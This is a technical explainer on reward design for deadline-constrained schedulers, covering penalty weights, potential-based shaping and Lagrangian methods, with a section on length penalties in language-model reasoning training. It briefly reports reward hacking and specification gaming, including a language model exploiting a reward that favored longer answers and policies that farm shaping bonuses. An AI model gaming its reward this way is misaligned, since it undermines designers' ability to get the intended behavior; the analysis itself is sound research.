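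A reward based on energy use alone can favor a scheduler that completes few jobs. In *Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems*, John (2026) compared a learned scheduler with several fixed rules on a simulated system of 100 machines. One rule used 155 kWh of energy, against 878 kWh for assigning jobs at random, but it completed only 280 of 1,000 jobs.

A server that can't interrupt its jobs should sometimes idle to protect a hard deadline. Suppose an ordinary job earns 1 point, but starting it now has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making an urgent job miss its deadline. If each miss carries a 30,000-point penalty, the expected penalty is 3 points, which exceeds the reward, so the policy waits. If the deadline is actually soft and the designer chose 30,000 just to be safe, the server loses throughput unnecessarily.

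### Exchange rates in published schedulers

A designer can check a published reward by calculating how much of one outcome offsets another. TempoNet is the simplest case. Every job has a deadline, and the reward is +1 for a completion and −1 for a miss. If *N* jobs arrive and late jobs drop out of the system, the undiscounted total is *N* − 2 × (number of misses), so the policy with the fewest misses has the highest total. A reward of +1 for each completion and 0 for a miss would rank policies in the same order, so the penalty doesn't affect which policy scores highest.

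This is a reasonable reward for soft deadlines of equal importance. When the system is overloaded, it favors dropping the jobs that take the most processor time, regardless of their purpose. It would not work where jobs with deadlines compete against jobs without them. In the server example, a weight of 1 is below both thresholds, so the policy would abandon every hard job.

Two details of the design could weaken the penalty further. The completion term has no deadline check, so the policy regains the point it lost if a late job stays in the queue and eventually finishes. Fu and colleagues also put zero and all negative slack values in the lowest bin, so a job that must run immediately has the same urgency code as one that can no longer finish on time. Unless other inputs separate the two, the policy may spend time on a job whose penalty it cannot avoid.

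John's learned scheduler has a more complicated reward. Jobs belong to one of three classes, numbered 0 to 2, with 0 the most important. A job of class *p* earns 15 × (4 − *p*) points if it is on time and loses 20 × (4 − *p*) if it is late:

| Class | Deadline after arrival | On time | Late | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (0) | 1.5 × run-time | +60 | −80 | 140 |
| Batch (1) | 3 × run-time | +45 | −60 | 105 |
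| Best-effort (2) | 5 × run-time | +30 | −40 | 70 |

Each finished job also earns 100 points minus half a point for every second since it arrived, with a minimum of zero. Further terms subtract points for energy use and uneven load across machines.

Late jobs can score well under this reward. A 5-second best-effort job is due 25 seconds after it arrives. If it finishes at 30 seconds, it loses 40 points for lateness but gains 85 for completion, so it earns 45 points and two such jobs earn 90. A production job that finishes on time earns 160 points minus half its completion time in seconds, so the two late jobs outscore it only if it took more than 140 seconds. A production job that takes that long is on time only if it needs at least 93 seconds of processing, and only about 1.2% of jobs in John's simulated workload need that much.

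The last column of the table is a better guide to what the policy will learn, because it gives the points lost when an on-time job becomes late. Missing one production deadline loses 140 points and saving two batch deadlines gains 210, so a policy that makes this trade gains 70 points overall if completion times stay about the same. Missing the production deadline also brings a net gain if thirty other jobs each finish 10 seconds sooner, which adds 150 points, and the production job finishes less than 20 seconds later than it otherwise would.

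These rewards and penalties suit a service with soft deadlines. In John's simulation, the scheduler met 82.3% of deadlines, compared with 75.5% for random assignment. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the neural network has only a quarter of the weight in the score that assigns jobs to machines. Hand-written terms for load, memory, fit and priority make up the rest. As printed, the priority term ranks a job lower as its deadline approaches.

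### Credit and charges based on the amount of work

Some designs reward only work that arrives on time and have no separate penalty for misses. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2025) does this for a base station that sends large bursts of data to several users. When the last part of a packet arrives before the deadline, the scheduler receives a reward equal to the packet's full size. Otherwise, the system drops the packet and the scheduler receives nothing, even if it had sent most of the data.

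Zhang and colleagues call these latency constraints hard, but a miss forfeits only the credit for that packet, so the deadlines are firm in Buttazzo's terms. They note that their reward avoids the need for a constrained problem with separate costs but is sparse, since a large packet takes many time slots to send and earns nothing until the last one. To speed up learning, they reuse policies trained in similar settings, add a policy based on expert rules and train on stored experience.

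Rewarding jobs by size removes much of the bias against long jobs. Suppose finishing a hard job in the server example earned 4 points if it's small and 8 if it's large, instead of 1. The total return would then be 10 for either size (4 + 6 or 8 + 2), the same as for abandoning the job. Any penalty above zero would make finishing better than abandoning for both sizes, as long as γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that finishes the job returns 6.2 if it's small and 5.0 if it's large, compared with 6.5 for abandoning it. Discounting reduces the credit for the hard job more than the credit for ordinary jobs because the hard job's credit all arrives in the last slot.

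Other designs penalize the amount of work left undone at the deadline. In the model of Yu and colleagues, the scheduler earns one unit of reward for each slot of processing, minus the processing cost, and at the deadline incurs a penalty *F*(*B*), where *B* is the unfinished work. The function is convex, so each further unit left undone adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Such a penalty suits electric cars, because a driver whose battery is 90% charged can usually still get home.

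A quadratic penalty makes less sense when a partial result is useless. Under the penalty 0.2*B², which Yu and colleagues use in several tests, one job that is ten units short loses 20 points, while ten jobs that are each one unit short lose 2 points in total, so ten misses are penalized less than one. In the server example, with the same penalty and no credit for partial work, the best policy does much of the work but misses every deadline. It leaves two or three of a small hard job's four slots undone, for a return of 7.2 instead of the 7 it would get for finishing. On a large job, it stops after five or six of the eight slots, for a return of 3.2 instead of 3.

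Yu and colleagues say that a penalty much higher than the processing cost can harden their soft deadlines. They tested this with the aim of finishing as many jobs as possible, using a penalty of 10 per unfinished unit and a profit of only 0.05 per processed unit. They then modified the index policy to give priority to jobs with less slack and more work remaining. The modified policy earned more total reward but finished fewer jobs, because it left many slightly incomplete. Although the penalty was large, it still depended on the amount of unfinished work, not the number of missed deadlines. Giving priority to jobs with less work remaining finished more jobs.

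The size of the penalty matters too. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, extend this model to two classes of driver: class A, with small jobs and plenty of slack, and class B, with large jobs and little slack. They call the departure deadlines hard, but in their first test the penalty for an unfinished unit is only 1.5 points, and the reward for a processed unit is 0.8. Sharma and Meshram show that the ordinary index policy favors class A, and they address this by raising the priority of a class when it falls behind its target.

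In a second test, the rewards and penalties themselves favor class A. Sharma and Meshram add a bonus for completing a job and a penalty for effort wasted on jobs that later miss their deadlines. Finishing a 4-slot class A job instead of ignoring it is worth 21 points, or 5.3 per slot, while finishing a 12-slot class B job is worth 17.1 points, or 1.4 per slot. These figures include the penalties avoided and ignore discounting, which is slight in their test.

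The charge for wasted effort is supposed to discourage work on jobs that are unlikely to finish, but it's too small at the published weights. One slot spent on a class A job that is certain to miss its deadline earns 2 points for service, reduces the unfinished-work penalty by 1.5 and adds 0.2 in wasted effort, for a net gain of 3.3 points. That is more than twice the value of a slot spent finishing a class B job. A policy that maximized this reward could therefore work on a class A job with no chance of finishing while a class B job that could have finished misses its deadline.

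### Five rewards for one radio scheduler

When a trained scheduler performs badly, it's often unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault. Omer, Malandra and colleagues, in *Performance Evaluation of 5G Delay-Sensitive Single-Carrier Multi-User Downlink Scheduling*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing a problem small enough to solve exactly. A base station serves one of two users in each millisecond. Each user has a ten-packet buffer, and packets that arrive when it is full are lost. The reward applies a weighted penalty to these losses, as it would to deadline misses.

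Four of the five reward functions penalize packets waiting in the buffers, in slightly different ways. The fifth gives a positive reward for each packet sent. All five also subtract a weight α for each packet lost, and Omer and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100. They computed the best policy for each combination of reward function and α, and compared it with Max-Weight, a standard rule that accounts for both queue length and channel quality.

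With α = 0, the four rewards that penalize waiting led to more lost packets than the reward for packets sent. When both users received data at 250 kilobits per second over similar channels, delay was 7.6% to 8.1% lower, but losses were 58% to 63% higher. With channels of unequal quality, delay was only about 1% to 3% lower, and losses were 124% to 201% higher. A lost packet does not wait in a buffer, so without a penalty for losses, a policy can reduce its waiting penalty by losing packets.

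The reward for packets sent needed little or no penalty, because the scheduler already misses out on a point whenever it loses a packet it could have sent. Raising α from 0 to 100 reduced losses by at most 4.4%, while delay rose by 4.4% to 8.4%. The scheduler trained with this reward also had lower delay and fewer losses than Max-Weight in the cases the paper reports. For three of the other rewards, a higher α reduced losses but increased delay, so the designer would have to tune α.

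The remaining reward was far more sensitive to α. It charges for the change in queue length at each step, *bₜ₊₁* − *bₜ*, instead of the queue length itself. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these changes is

*Σₜ γᵗ(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) = −b₀ + (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗbₜ₊₁.*

The starting queue *b₀* is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving the usual penalty for waiting multiplied by 1 − γ. Omer and colleagues used γ = 0.98, which makes the waiting penalty one fiftieth as large. The penalty for losses isn't scaled down, so a loss weight of 20 in this reward has about the same effect as a weight of 1,000 in a reward that penalizes queue length directly.

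The study covers two users and one channel, and Omer and colleagues left deep reinforcement learning for later work. Their results are good evidence about what these rewards favor, but not about how easily a neural network would learn from them.

### A token limit in language-model training

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty when they train models to solve problems step by step. The model writes its reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually limits the number of tokens and cuts off any answer that reaches the limit. The limit works like a deadline, and the model is rewarded for correct answers instead of throughput.

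*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, fully describes one such reward. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens incur no length penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows linearly from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and an answer cut off before it reaches a result earns −2.

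A correct answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so the full penalty of 1 point offsets a 50-percentage-point gain in the chance of being correct. Writing 1,024 tokens beyond the free allowance incurs a penalty of 0.25 points, so it's worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 12.5 percentage points.

The gradual penalty replaced a sudden one, which the training program applied by default to every answer it cut off. The developers found that the sudden penalty added noise, because sound reasoning could receive a bad score just for being long. They first tried leaving the cut-off answers out of the updates, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and adding the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. The developers added these changes one after another, so the results don't show what the penalty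 would do on its own. Leaving missed deadlines out of the updates would be a bad idea for a scheduler with hard deadlines, because the policy would never learn from them.

Later work mostly found that heavier penalties reduced accuracy. *DARTS* (2026) reports that increasing the length penalty lowered performance by 2% to 7% across several tasks. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 3.9%. A uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely hurt performance on harder problems such as AIME. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question. The server example has a similar mismatch, because one fixed weight applies to jobs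 that take very different amounts of time.

Training sometimes broke down altogether. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes runs in which, once answers grew past a certain length, the penalty dominated the reward and accuracy gradually declined. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a more abrupt failure, often early in training, in which accuracy collapses as answers get shorter. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports collapses in both answer length and training in earlier methods. A model that gives very short answers to avoid a length penalty resembles a scheduler that refuses jobs to avoid misses.

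Most of these papers propose an alternative to the plain penalty, so their comparisons may be biased against it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) provides a more neutral comparison, having tested many training choices at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours. Its standard method interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a phrase to signal that time is up. Replacing the interruption with a penalty like DAPO's did not improve performance.

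The relative size of the penalty also varies between designs. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a correct answer 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1, before a further adjustment for length. The drop in reward from a wrong answer to an overlong one therefore equals the drop from a correct answer to a wrong one, whereas in DAPO the first drop is half the second.

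Removing the penalty can be worse if another part of the reward favors length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model on general questions with and without a length penalty. Without it, the final answers grew rapidly but the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The paper attributes this to the model exploiting a reward that favored longer responses. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together at a moderate pace, and the answers were shorter on average.

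## Adding shaping rewards without changing the goal

Even with a large enough penalty weight, a policy can learn very little, because the penalty arrives only when the deadline passes. Suppose an untrained policy in the server example tosses a coin in each slot to choose between the hard job and an ordinary one. It finishes a large hard job only if at least 8 of the 10 tosses favor that job, which happens in about 5.5% of windows with large jobs, or about one in 180 of all windows. If the job needed 80 slots out of 100, the chance would be less than one in a billion. The policy would then almost certainly miss the deadline in every training window, leaving no on-time result to compare with the misses.

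Even when some windows end well, the penalty doesn't show which choice mattered. In a window with a large job, the third ordinary job makes the miss certain, but the penalty comes seven slots later, after many choices that didn't affect it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem and notes that it makes reinforcement learning need a lot of data. Basic Q-learning is slow here because it updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. The first miss changes only the estimate for slot 10, a later one can change the estimate for slot 9, and so on back to slot 3.

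*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards so that feedback comes sooner. Training then maximizes the sum of the original and added rewards, so a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best.

### Bonuses that a policy can farm

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of the problem. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back then gains a point every two moves, so without discounting, a policy that never reaches the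 goal can eventually earn more than one that does.

The same thing can happen in the server example. Suppose the penalty weight is 8, just above the break-even weight for large jobs, and the designer adds 1.5 points for every slot of work on the hard job. Suppose also that the server can restart a job, which discards the work done so far.

| Policy | Return with a small hard job | Return with a large hard job |
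|---|---|---|
| Finishes the hard job once and serves ordinary jobs in the other slots | 7 + 6 = 13 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Restarts the hard job and finishes it in slot 10 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 1 + 15 = 16 |

With a small job, the policy can work for three slots, restart, work for three more, restart again and then finish in the last four. It collects the bonus in all ten slots, compared with an average of 6.6 for EDF, and completes one job per window. This is specification gaming, in which a policy scores well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The policy still meets the deadline, but it leaves no slack, so any overrun in the last run causes a miss.

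An ordinary job earns 1 point per slot, so restarting increases the total reward whenever the bonus is higher than that. A smaller bonus removes the incentive to restart but still changes the tradeoff between throughput and deadlines. At half a point per slot, the break-even penalty weights fall from 3 and 7 to 1 and 3. This does no harm if the deadline is hard, but a designer who chose a weight to reflect how bad it is to miss a soft deadline would get a different policy from the one that weight implies.

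### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a score, and adds this reward to each step:

*F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).*

A policy usually gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty for moving back. If γ is 1, these bonuses and penalties cancel when the policy returns to a state it has already visited. For example, if Φ is the number of slots of work done on the hard job, a policy that restarts the job after three slots loses the 3 points it earned for them.

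The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of *n* steps shows why:

*[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).*

The first bracket contributes γΦ(*s₁*) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s₁*), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last (a telescoping sum). The starting state *s₀* does not depend on the policy, so if the potential of the final state is zero, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(*s₀*) averaged over the possible starting states.

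This argument also shows that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, since a policy whose return is 2 points below the optimum is still 2 points below it after shaping. Klassen presents another proof, based on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the same.

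According to the notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the problem. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the server example, an extra point in every slot adds 10 to every policy's return, because every window has ten slots. But if episodes end when a task is finished, the same bonus rewards the policy for taking longer.

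### Conditions that implementations break

The cancellation is easy to break in code. Φ must be a function of the state, so the penalty for losing progress has to match the reward for making it. A program that clips negative shaping rewards to zero removes the penalty for restarting a job, so the policy can again collect the bonus repeatedly by restarting.

The γ in the shaping reward must also be the discount factor used in training. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(*sₜ₊₁*) − Φ(*sₜ*), the discounted sum over a long run contains an extra term, (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the potentials. The policy then gets a small reward for every step it spends in a high-potential state. This term left one of Omer and colleagues' radio-scheduler rewards with only a weak penalty for waiting.

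A more direct mistake is to add Φ itself to the reward at every step instead of the change in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping and compares it with the potential-based form on a locomotion task. If a scheduler receives its slack as a reward in every slot until the hard job is finished, it can gain reward by leaving the job unfinished while the slack is positive.

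Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state where rewards stop. Klassen gives this condition and also requires the end state's potential to be zero. If a run never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the last term in the sum shrinks to zero.

### A safe potential from slack

A simple potential for the server example marks the states in which a miss is already certain:

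*Φ(s) = −8 if the hard job is unfinished and its slack is below zero, and 0 otherwise.*

The potential is also 0 once the window has ended. The 8 is the penalty weight. The table shows a policy that serves only ordinary jobs in a window containing a large hard job, and it uses γ = 1.

| Slot | Slack after the slot | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
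| 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −8 | −7 |
| 4 to 9, each | −2 to −7 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | −8 | +1 − 8 = −7 | +8 | +1 |

The return is 2 with or without shaping, but the penalty now falls on the third slot, where the policy makes the miss certain. There, choosing an ordinary job gives an immediate reward of −7 and working on the hard job gives 0, so even a policy that looks only one slot ahead would choose correctly. The random policy described earlier also gets useful feedback from almost every window with a large job, without first having to finish one by luck.

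A policy that never lets the slack fall below zero receives no shaping rewards. Restarting work can't earn any either. If a restart leaves too little time to finish the job, the policy immediately receives the 8-point penalty.

Shaping cannot correct a penalty weight that is too low. With γ = 0.9, applying the penalty early and never refunding it lowers the break-even weights, but the slack potential leaves them at 3.7 and 10.9. It subtracts 7.2 points in the third slot, then adds 0.8 in each of the next six and 8 in the last, so the discounted sum is exactly zero. A weight of 8 is therefore still too low for large jobs, and shaping only helps the policy learn to abandon them sooner. The designer has to choose an adequate weight before adding shaping.

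Slack depends on time, so Φ does too. The policy's state can include the time left, or the designer can use a separate potential for each time step. *Reward Shaping* proves, by working backwards from the last step, that the second option does not change the goal, and credits this extension to a 2012 paper by Devlin and Kudenko.

When run-times are uncertain, the designer can calculate Φ from an estimate of the remaining work. A bad estimate may slow training, but the sum still telescopes, so the best policy stays the same. In a simulator, the designer can use the true remaining work even if the policy doesn't observe it, because the starting potential doesn't depend on the policy's actions.

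### Potentials at the end of an episode

The last potential in the sum has to be zero, or at least the same however the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states in which breaking this rule changes the best policy. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the best policy enters the second. Suppose the first has a potential of 1,000, the second has 10 and the state before them has 0. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the policy that maximizes them enters the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

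Grześ earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero. He later found that this only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials. Setting the potential of the end state to zero works because the final step then subtracts whatever potential the policy has accumulated. *Reward Shaping* has the same effect by subtracting the final potential from the last reward.

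In the server example, forgetting this rule doubles the penalty for a missed deadline to 16 points, because Φ stays at −8 after the miss and the shaping reward in slot 10 is 0 instead of +8. For a hard deadline, this error is on the safe side. But if the potential counts slots of progress, the same mistake lets the policy keep a point for every slot of work in an unfinished job.

Grześ points out that any state can be an end state if training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. The potential must then be zero in the state where an episode stops, but that same state keeps its usual potential when an episode passes through it.

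When the cut-off exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state to the return. This method is an exception to the rule, because shaping lowers the estimated value by Φ(*sₙ*), which cancels the leftover potential in the sum. The designer should keep the final state's usual potential, since setting it to zero would create the error that the rule is meant to prevent.

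Several learned schedulers may also share one system. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies where no scheduler can gain by changing only its own policy. Potential-based shaping normally leaves these equilibria unchanged, but Grześ shows that a nonzero potential at the final state can add a new one. In his example, two agents play a two-step game whose outcomes are worth 10, 9 and −10. If the worst outcome has a large enough potential, both agents going there becomes an equilibrium.

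### Choosing a potential that helps

The theorem allows any potential Φ, even a useless one, and Klassen explains in lecture slides how to choose a good one. If Φ equals the best return obtainable from each state, the best shaped return from every state is zero, and a wrong action immediately gives a negative expected shaped reward. Nobody knows that function before training, but a rough estimate can still help.

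Ng and colleagues tested shaping rewards on a grid where each step cost 1 point and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and was random otherwise. They estimated the return as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. In a second grid, the program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of these kinds can substantially reduce learning time. For a job with several processing stages, a designer could similarly raise the potential as each stage is completed.

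According to *Reward Shaping*, Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a designer can get the same advantages as shaping by adding the potential to the initial estimates in Q-learning. On this view, the potential is a first guess about which states are good that experience then corrects.

Rewards can also affect what a policy tries during training. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to set the population size of an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. The reward was the improvement in each round minus the number of candidates evaluated. Larger populations require more evaluations, and during the worst stretches of training the policy chose the smallest size almost everywhere. Taking a random action 20% of the time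 did not solve this.

Adding a constant to every reward produced policies that consistently outperformed a well-known policy derived from theory, across all the problem sizes studied. But episodes in this task end when the algorithm finds the solution or runs out of time, so adding a constant can change the penalty for a longer run. For a scheduler whose episodes vary in length, potential-based shaping is the safer way to encourage exploration.

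### Rewarding every on-time policy equally

A potential based on distance to the goal seems to reward speed, since a policy that moves directly collects its bonuses sooner. Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of shaping makes a policy move faster than necessary when it only needs to be on time, and they designed another reward to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a system without randomness, every fastest policy is on time if any on-time policy exists, because if a fastest policy were late, all the others would be too. An on-time policy need not be the fastest, however, since it can wait before it moves.

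Liu and colleagues use the example of a chain of four states, with the start at one end and the goal, B, at the other. At each step the policy moves one state forward or stays where it is, and the deadline is step 5. The simplest reward gives 10 points at step 5 if the policy is in B, so every on-time policy earns the same return, but there is no feedback before then. They add one point for each step that brings the policy closer to B. They conclude that the fastest policy now earns the highest return and call this reward hacking.

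With γ = 1, a policy that arrives at step 3 earns 3 points for progress and 10 at the deadline. One that arrives at step 4 also earns 13, so arriving a step earlier adds no reward. A policy that arrives at step 5 earns only 12, because at that step the formula gives the 10 points instead of the point for progress. If it gave both, all three policies would earn 13.

The preference for speed therefore comes from overwriting the reward in the last step, not from potential-based shaping. If training used discounting, leaving γ out of the shaping reward would create a further preference for speed. At γ = 0.9, the progress rewards would be worth 2.71 for a policy that moves at once and 2.44 for one that waits a step first. If the shaping reward includes the same γ as training, and Φ is minus the distance to B but zero at the end of the episode, the progress rewards are worth 3 to every policy at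 any discount factor.

Liu and colleagues' own reward subtracts the progress points after the policy has earned them. The policy earns these points until it reaches B, where it receives 10 more. The reward then subtracts the progress points gradually over the remaining steps, or all at once from the 10 points if the policy arrives exactly at the deadline. Every on-time policy should therefore total 10 points.

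| Arrival | Progress reward as printed | Progress reward with both payments in the last step | Liu and colleagues' reward as printed | Liu and colleagues' reward with equal installments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Step 4 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 5 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The printed formula does not quite achieve this because it divides the total deduction by the number of steps left, which shrinks over time. A policy that arrives at step 3 should lose 2 points, but it loses 1 at step 4 and 2 at step 5, for a total of 3. Keeping the divisor at its value on arrival makes the deductions equal and the total reward 10, which fits the paper's description of the method.

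A second version of the reward also makes every late episode total −10. If *P* is the probability of arriving on time, the expected return is 10*P* − 10(1 − *P*) = 20*P* − 10, so maximizing the return maximizes the chance of being on time. A policy whose return is within 1 point of the best possible has an on-time probability within 5 percentage points of the best possible. Liu and colleagues use this to convert a guarantee about returns into a guarantee about the probability of arriving on time.

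### The larger state and the test results

The repayments depend on the rewards the policy has already received, so the reward no longer depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues restore the Markov property with a model called an R-MDP, whose state also includes the time left, the list of past rewards and a flag for whether the policy has reached the target. Storing past rewards takes less memory than storing every past state, because each reward is a single number, but the list still grows with the deadline.

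Correct potential-based shaping requires less information in the state. In the chain example, it gives every on-time policy a return of 13 and every late one a return of 3, and the state needs to include only the position and the time left. If a policy could leave the target after reaching it, the state would also need to include the flag. The state doesn't need the reward history in either case.

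Liu and colleagues compared their reward with two others on simulated control tasks. One scores each step by how well the motion satisfies the task as written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. The other is based on the distances to the target and any obstacle. They trained policies on all three rewards with the same algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic. In the first task, the policy turns an electric motor to a set position, and in the second, it brings a rotating body to a set orientation. In some versions, the policy also had to avoid an unsafe region, and entering it counted as a failure.

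| Task | Deadline in steps | Liu and colleagues' reward | Temporal-logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, with unsafe region | 15 | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| | 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| | 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Orientation, target only | 15 | 63.6% | 51.5% | 8.8% |
| | 20 | 81.6% | 76.1% | 7.8% |
| | 30 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 10.2% |
| Orientation, with unsafe region | 15 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
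| | 20 | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| | 30 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

Their reward did best in every row, by the widest margins at the shorter deadlines. They say the gap narrows at later deadlines because the temporal-logic reward encourages speed, which makes a late deadline easy to meet. But they also prove that, in a system without randomness, the fastest policy meets every deadline that any policy can meet. If the temporal-logic reward had produced the fastest policy, that policy would have matched or beaten theirs at 15 steps too. The gap shows that training worked better with their reward, but it isn't evidence that hurrying caused the misses.

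Neither comparison reward is the shaped reward from the chain example, in either its printed or corrected form, so the experiments don't show whether repaying the progress points works better than a correct potential. The tables also omit the spread across training runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

Liu and colleagues tested the guarantee separately, on a simplified motor with six possible control inputs and a deadline of 100 steps. They used a learning algorithm with a known bound on how much experience it needs. At its best, the policy met the deadline in 98% of cases from 50 random starting points, which is within the guaranteed 5 points of the optimum, whatever the optimum is. Performance then fluctuated, which they attribute to overfitting. Even the best result is inadequate for a hard deadline, since it means one failure in 50.

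### When the fastest route is less punctual

Speed and punctuality can conflict when travel times or run times are random. Suppose a job must finish within 5 steps and can take one of two routes. The first takes 3 steps with probability 0.9 and 12 steps otherwise, so it averages 3.9 steps but misses the deadline 10% of the time. The second always takes 5 steps, so it is slower on average but never misses the deadline.

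A reward of −1 per step gives an average return of −3.9 for the first route and −5 for the second, so the policy learns to take the first, even though it misses more deadlines. Potential-based shaping would not change that choice, because it preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward. A penalty for each missed deadline changes the choice only if it is greater than 11, because the first route saves 1.1 steps on average and misses one deadline in ten.

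Liu and colleagues' second reward depends only on whether the job is on time. It therefore ranks the routes correctly without a weight to tune, giving 10 to the certain route and 8 to the faster one.

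## Letting training set the penalty

A designer who fixes the penalty weight has to know the break-even value in advance, and no fixed weight reliably produces a chosen miss rate such as 5%. With *Lagrangian methods*, the designer instead states the permitted miss rate, and the training program raises or lowers the weight until the policy meets that rate. This weight is called the *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ.

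### Turning the limit into a penalty

In the server example, let *J*(π) be the number of jobs that policy π completes per window and *M*(π) its miss rate. The CMDP asks for the highest *J* among policies whose miss rate is at most *B*. The *Lagrangian* puts both parts into one formula:

*L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(M(π) − B), with λ ≥ 0.*

For a given λ, the term λ*B* is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest *L* also has the highest *J* − λ*M*, which is throughput minus a penalty of λ for each miss. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this policy. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint.

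It remains to find the right price. A policy within the limit has *M* − *B* ≤ 0, so its *L* is at least as large as its *J*. The highest *L* that any policy reaches at a given λ is therefore an upper bound on the throughput of every policy within the limit. The best multiplier is the one that makes this bound as low as possible. The slope of the bound is *B* − *M*, where *M* is the miss rate of the best policy at that λ, so raising λ lowers the bound for as long as that policy misses too often. This gives a loop with two steps:

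1. Improve the policy, using a reward of throughput minus λ for each miss.
2. Measure the miss rate *M* and change λ to max(0, λ + η(*M* − *B*)), where η is a step size.

### A run with a 5% limit

Suppose the server's owner permits a 5% miss rate, λ starts at 0, and the step size is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the policy reaches its optimum before each change to λ and abandons a job if both choices are worth the same.

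| Update | λ | Hard jobs | Miss rate | Jobs per window | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All abandoned | 100% | 10 | +1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | All abandoned | 100% | 10 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | Large ones abandoned | 10% | 7.3 | +0.1 |
| 4 to 34 | 3.9 to 6.9 | Large ones abandoned | 10% | 7.3 | +0.1 each |
| 35 | 7.0 | Large ones abandoned | 10% | 7.3 | +0.1 |
| 36 | 7.1 | All finished | 0% | 6.6 | −0.1 |

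λ rises quickly while the policy misses every deadline. At a 10% miss rate, the policy is only 5 percentage points over the limit, so λ takes 32 small steps to get from 3.8 to 7. From then on, it alternates between 7.0 and 7.1.

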